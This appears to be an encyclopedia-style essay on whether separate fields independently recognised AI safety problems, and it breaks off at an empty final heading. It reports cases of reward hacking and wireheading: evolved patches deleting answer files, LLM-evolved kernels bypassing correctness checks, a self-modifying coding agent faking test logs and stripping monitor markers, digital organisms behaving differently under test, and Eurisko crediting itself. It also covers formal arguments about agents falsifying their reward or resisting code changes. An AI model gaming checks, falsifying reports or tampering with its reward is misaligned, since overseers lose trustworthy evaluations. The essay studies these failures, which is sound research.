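# Independent recognition of the same AI safety problems by separate research communities

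## Multiple discovery and the claim about AI safety problems

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups make the same finding without learning it from each other. Sociologists of science call such a case a multiple, and a finding with only one known discoverer a singleton. The prediction of Neptune is a standard multiple. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each calculated where an unseen planet had to be. The wheel may be a singleton. In the 1920s, the sociologist William F. Ogburn thought it very probable that people had invented it only once.

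AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence systems come to do harm that their builders did not intend, and how to prevent it. Researchers in other fields have described failures that closely resemble some of the problems it now works on. They include engineers who used simulated evolution to design circuits, economists who wrote about targets, statisticians, psychologists who studied people operating automatic machinery, computer security researchers, and critics of biased algorithms. If these are independent discoveries of the same problems, that affects how much credit anyone deserves for pointing out a safety problem, because someone else would presumably have done it.

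### The study of multiples

The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber drew attention to parallel inventions in 1917. Five years later, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas, listed 148 cases. The cases came from histories of science and technology and include logarithms, calculus, oxygen, natural selection, the telephone and the sewing machine. In Ogburn's account, even able inventors can only work with the knowledge and tools that their society already has. Ogburn thought it highly probable that, once the boat and the steam engine existed, somebody would combine them.

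In drawing up their list, Ogburn and Thomas had to judge what counted as the same discovery. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution of 1571 and William Harvey's of 1616 seemed too far apart. They kept the nebular hypothesis about the origin of the solar system, although Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant. Ogburn also saw that a rival list of inventions with only one inventor would prove little. Once an invention is widely known, nobody has occasion to make it again, so the lack of a second inventor does not show that there could not have been one.

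The term "multiples", short for multiple discoveries, comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Merton also noticed that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered independently many times. Over the previous century and a half, scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all remarked on independent discoveries and drawn much the same conclusion, that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Merton traced the main ingredients of this idea as far back as Francis Bacon.

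Merton had stated the thesis more strongly in a 1961 essay. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes the hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which means that singletons, discoveries made only once, are the cases that need special explanation. One piece of evidence is that other scientists repeated discoveries by the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, much of whose work remained unknown after his death. Another is that scientists keep early results secret, rush into print and fight over who was first, which makes sense if they expect a competitor to arrive soon. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this behavior among the more plausible arguments that singletons are discoveries others would have made if someone had not made them first.

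Merton still believed in scientific genius. He thought a genius does alone what a considerable number of less gifted scientists would eventually have done between them. He also held that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which are "still poorly identified" because we know who made a discovery but seldom how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Second and third discoveries are useful too. The first may be published and go unnoticed, and each repetition improves the chance that other scientists hear of the finding and use it.

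### Findings and problems

Nearly everything on the 1922 list is an answer to a problem, such as a law, an element, a planet, a method or a machine. Before Adams and Le Verrier each predicted Neptune's position, astronomers already knew that Uranus strayed from its calculated path and wanted to know why. Under Merton's two conditions, too, investigators are focused on a problem before the discovery. A list of answers therefore cannot settle whether people also recognize the same problems independently.

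A research community can "find" a problem in more than one sense. It can recognize the problem, which means noticing a kind of failure and describing it, whether or not anyone names it, generalizes it or does anything about it. An engineer who reports that a program passed its test by cheating has recognized a failure in this sense. A community can also write a problem statement, which describes the failure in general terms so that other researchers can see what they would have to solve and why it matters. A community could recognize the same kind of failure many times without ever writing a problem statement.

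### The reference list of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known list of AI safety problems, describes five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

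- Negative side effects arise when an objective covers one task and ignores everything around it. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a gap between the score and what its designers intended. A robot that earns reward for an office free of visible mess can switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and set aside a stray phone, but it can ask the owners only now and then.
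- Safe exploration is learning by trial and error without trying anything disastrous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Cleaning strategies from an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts these problems by where the design goes wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has specified the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer has the right objective, or some way to evaluate it, but evaluating it often is impractical. With safe exploration and distribution shift, the system can cause harm even when the objective is correct, because it learns from poor or insufficient data.

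Amodei and colleagues did not present their five problems as new. They took examples of reward hacking from genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions by imitating natural selection, and borrowed Goodhart's law from economics, which holds that a measure fails once it becomes a target. They also cited earlier theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own reward. They drew on statistics and econometrics for distribution shift, and compared side effects to externalities, the economic term for costs that fall on bystanders. They considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five. Reward hacking and side effects had the least earlier research, and for these they hoped to "more clearly define the problem". They mentioned fairness and security as related topics outside the list.

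The paper reflects the state of AI in 2016. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing it on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion of AI safety risks as hypothetical and speculative. The paper acknowledged that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that designers could correct it without much harm. Reward hacking has since become a practical problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training neural networks by reward, treats it as a daily issue. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for covering users with a signal and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), the behavior has persisted across generations of language models, which still flatter their users and pad their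 answers to score well.

### The argument from repeated recognition

This list resembles older work in other fields, which suggests a five-step argument that nobody's statement of a safety problem was indispensable.

1. Separate research communities recognized these problems.
2. They did so independently.
3. They recognized the same problems.
4. What people find repeatedly, somebody would have found anyway.
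5. So no one's problem statement was irreplaceable.

Step 1 requires only recognition of a problem, so an anecdote in a conference paper is enough evidence. Two recent works from within the field lend some support to this step. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research, reports that the types of risk studied in the field closely resemble those in established safety engineering, such as in aviation and nuclear power. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats researchers who study changing data and those who study AI safety as two communities with shared interests, and matches particular causes of distribution shift to particular safety problems. However, similarities that scholars identify afterward do not show who knew what at the time.

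Step 2 is a claim about what people had not read or heard. If a problem reached a second community from the first through reading, citation or people who moved between fields, the case is one of transfer. It shows that the problem spread readily between communities, but not that the second would have found it independently.

Step 3 depends on how alike two failures must be to count as the same one, a difficulty Ogburn and Thomas also had with the circulation of the blood. People sometimes add that the other communities recognized these failures "without safety framing". Safety framing means presenting a failure as a danger that grows with the power or spread of AI systems, and not only as a bug, a bias or a cost. If the added claim is true, people could notice these failures without worrying about powerful AI, which supports the argument. But someone can reply that the growing danger was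 part of the problem, so a community that left it out had recognized only part of the problem.

Step 4 moves the argument from the historical record to counterfactual impact, which is the difference a contribution made compared with what would have happened without it. *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that a discovery probably had little counterfactual impact if someone else would have made it shortly afterward, and that researchers who want a lot of impact of this kind should take inspiration from discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

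According to one reply to *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a singleton is hard to verify unless people ignored it for a long time, as they did Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. Yet several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, so it is unclear how much difference Mendel made. The reply adds that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Albert Einstein may only have been the first to reach ideas that their fields were ready for.

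Step 5 is the claim that somebody had to state the problems, but it didn't have to be the particular people who did. A few good examples aren't enough to support this, because the fact that several communities recognized one problem is not direct evidence about a problem that only one community recognized.

### The case for problem statements

The opposing view holds that formulating problems is the least replaceable work in AI safety. Its best starting point is Merton's second condition, that discoveries come in multiples once many investigators attend to a problem. Investigators attend to a problem because someone has stated it. A defender of the view can therefore accept everything Merton wrote about solutions, which are replaceable because many people are already working on the question, and still argue that formulating the question is less replaceable because nobody is working on it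 until someone asks it.

*On Really Trying*, a page on gwern.net, reproduces a passage that illustrates the intuition. The writer poses a puzzle that some of the greatest statisticians in history had failed to solve on their own, then says the reader has already had a great deal of help from hearing "exactly the correct question" and learning that an answer is possible.

The claim of multiple discovery also depends heavily on the difference between noticing a failure and stating a problem. Someone who catches a system exploiting its score can patch that one score and carry on. Amodei and colleagues proposed looking for general causes of reward hacking, such as goals that a system can observe only in part, because reducing a general cause would help with many designs at once. They acknowledged that one might instead think that instances of reward hacking have little in common, and that each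 reflects a designer's incompetence rather than a topic for research. If the contribution is to identify general causes, then ten communities could each have recorded an instance of reward hacking without any of them making that contribution. The idea of multiple discovery has a similar history. By Merton's account, observers had rediscovered it for centuries, but it stayed "static".

Another argument for the view is that stating a problem earlier lets work on it begin earlier, even if someone else would have stated it eventually. When AI systems become more capable every year, a five-year delay could mean that researchers start studying a failure only after the systems that show it are in wide use. A defender of problem statements can therefore accept that someone else would have stated the problem, because what matters is how much later they would have done so.

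Defenders can also point to what followed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning the concerns of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom into a technical research agenda. About a year and a half after the 2016 paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented small simulated environments built around several of the same problems. The two learning algorithms it tested became quite good at earning the visible reward, but failed wherever that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The 2017 paper draws on earlier literatures for two of the problems, citing a 2009 book for distribution shift and a 2014 paper for safe exploration. For side effects it cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and for reward gaming, its name for reward hacking, it cites another 2016 piece that Amodei co-authored.

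## Exploited fitness functions in evolutionary computation

Researchers in evolutionary computation, the field that includes genetic algorithms, had encountered reward hacking for more than twenty years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) listed it as a safety problem. These researchers usually corrected the fitness function, finished the experiment and remembered the episode as a funny story.

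### How simulated evolution works

Suppose an engineer wants to make a legged robot walk. An evolutionary algorithm would go about it like this:

1. The program creates a population of candidate controllers, often at random.
2. It tries out each one in a simulator and gives it a score. The scoring rule is the fitness function, which here might be the distance the robot covers before it falls.
3. It keeps the candidates with the best scores and discards the rest. This step is selection.
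4. It refills the population with copies of the survivors, making small random changes (mutations) and often combining parts of two parents. This step is variation.
5. It goes back to step 2 and repeats the cycle, perhaps a hundred times.

In this procedure, only the score carries information about what the engineer wants. Mutations are random, so no candidate is trying to walk or to cheat. If one controller in three hundred scores well through a flaw in the simulator, its descendants take over the population just as a good walker's would.

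Flaws can also be easier to find than proper solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of unexpected results from across the field. In one of them, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light. The textbook design steers with slight turns to either side, but many of the evolved robots spun their way there. A very large share of the possible genetic codes produced spinning, and only a tiny share produced the textbook behavior. Spinning was a good solution here, and sturdier than the textbook one. But a random search favors solutions that are common and score well, and sometimes those are loopholes.

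### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, published a set of virtual creatures that had evolved to swim, walk and jump. They were made of jointed blocks and controlled by simple neural networks. To evolve walkers, Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the early runs produced tall, stiff creatures that fell over, some of which turned somersaults to keep moving. When a pole topples without slipping, its center of mass moves sideways by half its height, so a creature could score well just by being tall and falling over.

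Sims fixed this problem by running the simulator without friction or muscle forces until each creature had collapsed and its center of mass had stopped sinking, and only then measuring its speed. Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. The simulator at first calculated movement in time steps, using a simple method that became inaccurate when things moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims expected evolving creatures to find any bug that leaked energy, and called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

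A repaired score can have its own loophole. Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures seemed to improve their jumps nearly tenfold. These creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

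William Punch had a similar experience with a group of physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at a single point in space. They patched their energy model to rule this out, but the algorithm's next solution broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg, published in 2009, evolves patches for faulty software. Its fitness function counts the tests that a patched program passes. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on it mainly as an existence proof that a machine could generate useful patches for nontrivial bugs. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, discusses some of its other patches in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*.

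MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

In other experiments, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test code gave a perfect score to that candidate and to the others in its population. The researchers noticed many perfect scores appearing at once, inspected the programs, and found that all of them were still broken.

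Weimer drew a lesson about the quality of tests, and the cure was generally to write more of them. He compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub and then points out that nobody mentioned washing. GenProg first dealt with a security hole in a small web server by removing the server's ability to receive data from users, which none of the five tests covered. With a sixth test, it produced a good repair. Other loopholes required limits on what a program could do. For instance, when the experimenters capped the processor time a candidate could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

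Weimer also went somewhat beyond anecdote, arguing that a repair can only be as good as the weaker of the repair technique and the test suite. He advised researchers to check whether a program that is empty, never finishes or always crashes could pass a given test. He also urged the field to measure the test suites it used or generate better ones. This is close to a problem statement in the sense used here, because he described a general weakness and told other researchers what to work on. He did not frame it as a safety problem. The harm he had in mind was a bad patch or a wasted experiment, although one batch of programs sent developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam.

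### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. An organism that copies itself faster leaves more descendants, without anyone assigning it a score, and it can speed itself up by performing certain computational tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate that effect, he had to stop them from getting faster at copying.

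He therefore set the system to pause at every mutation, move the mutant to a separate test environment and measure how fast it copied itself there. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, as planned, but then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. They passed the test, then copied themselves quickly once they were back in the main population. The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested. Ofria's test deleted mutants that copied themselves quickly everywhere and spared any that happened to do so only outside the test, so it selected for evasion.

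Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. The organisms then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still gain an advantage afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. Ofria instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and removed any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

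### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. A computer built each candidate on a board of programmable switches and measured the physical circuit. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, gave the score for any circuit running above 60 cycles per second as:

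fitness = a + k × (lowest f ÷ highest f) × (target − |target − f|)

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over 20 samples, and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards steadiness, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target. A circuit at 60 cycles per second or below scored only *a*.

The loophole was in the term *a*, which rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell found that he needed this reward to get evolution going, because networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance and selection had no oscillators to favor at the start. But it also rewarded amplifiers. Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, yet an oscilloscope showed weak signals with unstable frequencies. These circuits seemed to be amplifying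 radio waves from nearby PCs, which stayed regular during the two-millisecond measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Bird and Layzell recognized that the circuits had exploited the fitness function, but they reported no fix. AI safety writers would later cite the episode as a failure, but Bird and Layzell saw it as a success because a device had acquired a sense its designers had not given it. They knew of only one earlier example, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They drew conclusions about biology and robot design, arguing that a simulation cannot produce a really new sensor because its programmer has to decide beforehand what the simulated creature could detect.

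### Stories passed on by word of mouth

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* began with a call for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. The organizers received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a coauthor. The organizers wanted first-hand accounts because the stories had until then spread mainly by word of mouth. Researchers told them in their groups and at conferences, and used them as "comic relief during talks." In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims advertises a reel of outtakes on his website as "Virtual Creature Bloopers."

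Lehman and colleagues explain why so few of these cases had been published. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a journal article. The cases also tended to interfere with the research, and papers by convention report the final experiment and omit the failed ones. So researchers treated an exploit as an obstacle to fix and did not report it.

The collection somewhat overstates its case when it describes the phenomenon as common knowledge that is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature." Sims had mentioned the falling creatures in 1994. In 1999, Marc Schoenauer and colleagues published a case from geophysics in which an algorithm that inferred rock layers from echoes scored very well with jumbled polyhedra that no geologist would accept. They called their paper *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*, already treating such exploits as regular and useful.

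In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some candidates applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which made the landing appear perfectly gentle. This result led Feldt to propose that engineers deliberately use evolution to find bugs and clarify requirements.

The collection is weak evidence of how common such exploits are. Its organizers asked for surprising stories and picked the best, and they call the result a "greatest hits" album. Only some of the 32 stories are about exploited scores or simulator bugs. Others are about solutions that were better than anyone expected or that resembled something in nature. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but they base this on experience, not a count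 of cases. They suggest a survey as future work.

The oral tradition also affects how to count independent discoveries. Sims, Ofria, Weimer and the rest worked in overlapping fields where such stories circulated, and later researchers may well have heard some before meeting a case of their own. It therefore seems safer to count evolutionary computation as one community that recognized the problem many times than to count each researcher separately. That community's recognition looks independent of AI safety, because there was hardly any AI safety literature for Sims to read in 1994.

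Lehman and colleagues' 2018 summary of the field's experience cannot count as a further independent discovery, because it draws on economics, biology and AI safety. They compare exploited fitness functions to Goodhart's law and the similar law of the social scientist Donald Campbell. They quote "you get what you select for," which they call the first rule of directed evolution, the branch of biology that breeds proteins and other molecules in the laboratory. They also cite the AI safety literature by name, including its work on reward hacking and side effects, and advise particular care in safety-critical applications.

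### How the stories reached AI safety

The evolved radio was the first example to appear in AI safety writing. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, Nick Bostrom alluded to it in passing in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Two years later, Amodei and colleagues cited Bird and Layzell's paper in their section on reward hacking, where they described a circuit that was supposed to keep time but turned into a radio.

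In the same sentence they cited work by Adrian Thompson, who had evolved a circuit on a chip to tell a high tone from a low one. Both circuits fit what Amodei and colleagues wanted, which was examples of unexpected but formally correct results. Unlike the radio, which got its score without doing its task, Thompson's circuit did distinguish the tones, although it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on quirks of that one chip. Lehman and colleagues class it with the solutions that exceeded expectations.

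In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of such cases that began with 30 examples. She took them from existing lists, including Lehman's, and readers submitted more through an online form. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had about 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking.

These examples all reached AI safety from evolutionary computation. Safety researchers read about the radio and the falling creatures and cited their sources. The examples therefore show that researchers in evolutionary computation recognized the problem early, but they are not evidence that safety researchers would have collected such cases on their own.

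People began to use the stories for a different purpose. An engineer who hears about the empty list learns to write a better test for sorting programs. Krakovna has used her list to argue that this kind of repair does not scale. People who hear one example tend to reply that you can just close that loophole, but they find that harder to say after fifty. The list became a standard reference in AI safety, although she spent only about ten hours on it in its first years and other people did most of the work of finding and describing the cases. This slightly supports the view that stating a problem is a contribution separate from noticing it. The short time it took is also awkward for that view, because somebody else could easily have done the same.

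### Evolution driven by language models

Newer evolutionary systems have a language model write the variations, so each change is an informed guess at better code instead of a random mutation, but these systems still exploit their evaluators.

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Each kernel had to produce the right output and was then scored on its speed. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside users soon ran the kernels and found that one of the most impressive was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana acknowledged that the system had cheated, in a number of cases by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the check for correct output. The company treated this as a fault in its evaluation,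 which it tightened, much as Weimer's team had added tests to GenProg.

Mathematicians met the same problem later that year. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Terence Tao, a co-author, described a search for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The scoring program allowed for tiny rounding errors, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many of the corners so close together that the program could not detect differences between the distances. The mathematicians also responded by making the scoring program stricter, and they learned that writing a strict one takes real effort.

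*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does present an exploited fitness function as a safety problem. The system is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps an archive of them to build on. The researchers noticed that the agent sometimes claimed to have run tests when it hadn't, and produced a fake log to match. They then tried to evolve the agent out of this habit, scoring each version with a program that looked for special markers in its logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The researchers called this objective hacking. They discussed it alongside the risks of self-modifying AI, and stressed that they had kept the system in a sandbox under human oversight. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, had helped to organize the 2018 collection of anecdotes.

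## Agents that take over their own reward signal

The coding agent that earned a perfect score by removing the markers from its logs tampered with the measurement instead of improving its behavior. This is usually called wireheading, which means gaining reward by taking control of the reward signal, or the sensors that feed it, instead of doing the task. Wireheading is a kind of reward hacking, and the evolved software patch that deleted the files of correct answers was an earlier case of it. The name "wireheading" comes indirectly from experiments on rats.

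### Rats and wireheads

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a small current through an electrode implanted in their brains. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2014) describes animals that pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, ignored food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. Normally a rat has to eat or mate to get this kind of reward, but the lever provided it directly. Yampolskiy compares this to counterfeiting, because a counterfeiter gets money without producing the goods whose value money is supposed to measure.

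The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), people run current into the pleasure centers of their own brains, and a detective investigates a man who starved to death while plugged in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, brought the term into writing about the dangers of AI with his book-length document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* traces the word to Niven's story and to a later novel by Spider Robinson.

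Olds and Milner were studying how reward works in the brain and made no claim about machines, though later writers reasoned from their example. A computer scientist at Stanford was the first person in this line to clearly recognize a problem with AI.

### The Eurisko episodes

Douglas Lenat began building Eurisko, a program for discovering new concepts and new heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next), in the late 1970s. It became well known through Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program fought some 10,000 simulated battles and designed a fleet that won the American championship in 1981.

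Eurisko stored every concept as a record with labeled slots, including one for the concept's worth, on a scale up to about 1,000, and one for who or what created it. Lenat stored heuristics in the same format, so the program could rate, combine and rewrite its own rules just as it did its spaceships. This was the main idea of the design, but it also gave the rules access to the system that rated them.

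One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced soon had a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but couldn't see why it was so valuable. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson wrote that it had in effect learned how to cheat.

Lenat's group found this hard to fix because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could also have rewritten any safeguard. The group eventually put a small part of the program on a protected level that the rest could not modify. Lenat presented the episode in 1983 as a strange bug and did not suggest that it would become dangerous in a more powerful system. But his account goes further than the usual anecdote about an exploited fitness function, because he recognized that the bug belonged to a generic type and explained why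 that type was difficult to prevent.

In the other famous Eurisko story, the program switched itself off. Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Lenat eventually added a rule against this that Eurisko could not modify. The story fits the definition of wireheading less well, because Eurisko replaced its goal with an easier one rather than falsifying a measurement.

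Yampolskiy attributes the shutdown story to Lenat's 1983 article, but this is doubtful. After the self-crediting rule, Lenat describes a different bug there, a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, which was one of the first to be deleted as a result. The shutdown passage seems to look back on the late 1970s from some distance, so Lenat probably wrote it later. It was in circulation by July 1999, when the mailing-list post *Re: Human minds on Windows(?)* quoted it in a reply to Yudkowsky.

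### AIXI and Hutter's doubt

Eurisko was a real program with particular flaws, and someone could dismiss its cheating as bad engineering. That is harder with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At every step AIXI receives an observation, part of which is a reward, and chooses an action. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so it chooses like this:

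1. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its environment works.
2. It discards all programs that would have produced different observations from the ones it has received.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore counts about a thousandth as much, which is a precise way of preferring simple explanations.
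4. It works out the expected total reward of every course of action under these weights, and takes the first step of the best one.

No computer could run AIXI, but theorists study it because it shows what a very intelligent agent would do with a given objective. If AIXI fails to do what its designers intended, the reason can't be that it lacked the intelligence to understand its situation.

The usual mathematical model places the agent outside its environment and lets the two only exchange signals, but a real machine's sensors and reward circuits are part of the world it acts on. In his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback if there was nobody to manipulate. But he thought AIXI would probably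 resist hacking its own reward, because this was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this possibility more formally. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs the program on each signal from the world, and the agent observes the result. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

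Ring and Orseau compared four agents that choose actions in the same way as AIXI but differ in what they value.

- The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation, and maximizes the total over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff for reaching a goal, and the payoff halves with every step of delay. It judges from its observations alone whether it has reached the goal.
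- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant future step.

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show it a reward of 1 at every step. To find out when it will do so, let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and let r be the average reward it would get in a world with a box if it left the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare the value per step of the two options:

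using the box > P × 1

not using the box < P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P × (1 − r)

The first line allows for the worst case, in which an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. The second line assumes that an agent in a world without a box earns a perfect reward by honest work. Both assumptions count against the box. The agent will still use it once the first bound reaches the second, which means once P > 1 − P × (1 − r). Rearranging gives P × (2 − r) > 1, or

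P > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, the threshold probability is 1/1.5, or 2/3. At that probability, using the box is worth at least 0.67 per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3, or 0.67. The threshold falls to 1/2 if the agent earns nothing from honest work and rises to about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. Only an agent that already gets the maximum reward from honest work would have no reason to switch.

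These thresholds are upper limits, and an agent might well switch earlier. For example, if honest work earns 0.5 whether or not there is a box, an agent that risks earning nothing by trying would switch as soon as P exceeded 1/2. However, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists, so the argument does not apply to an agent that never finds out it can alter its inputs.

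The goal-seeking agent can be even quicker to use the box. It finds the shortest series of observations that would count as success and programs the box to display it. If the fake takes two steps and the real task takes ten, the fake gives 2^8 = 256 times as much utility, so the agent will use the box as soon as it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 256. The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, to replace a complicated world with a sequence that is easy to predict.

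The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for such a sequence, because it gains only from observations that rule out some of the environments it still considers possible. It can't learn what lies behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself. If it used the box constantly, it could learn that its world contained a box, but not which of the possible worlds with a box it was in. The other three agents also judge their success by what they observe, but they can use the box to produce the observations they need.

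Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal knowledge-seeking agent, which already knows the true environment, would not use the box consistently, though it might use it occasionally. They expect an agent that has to learn the environment to behave similarly. They call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with one whose only aim is to keep its original code. The two behave identically in a simplified case where the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that gets no reward. The box already guarantees the reward-seeking agent full reward, so it can only lose by being changed.

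This result weakens Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist. People who take hard drugs may lose the ability to look after themselves, but Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information about the world, because it only has to falsify the part of its observation that carries the reward. It can therefore collect full reward while watching for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off because they have to replace what they observe, which blinds them.

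In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat experiment, since in both cases an action raises the reward directly. He considers the box a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents that have no reward signal.

### Whether the case lacked a safety framing

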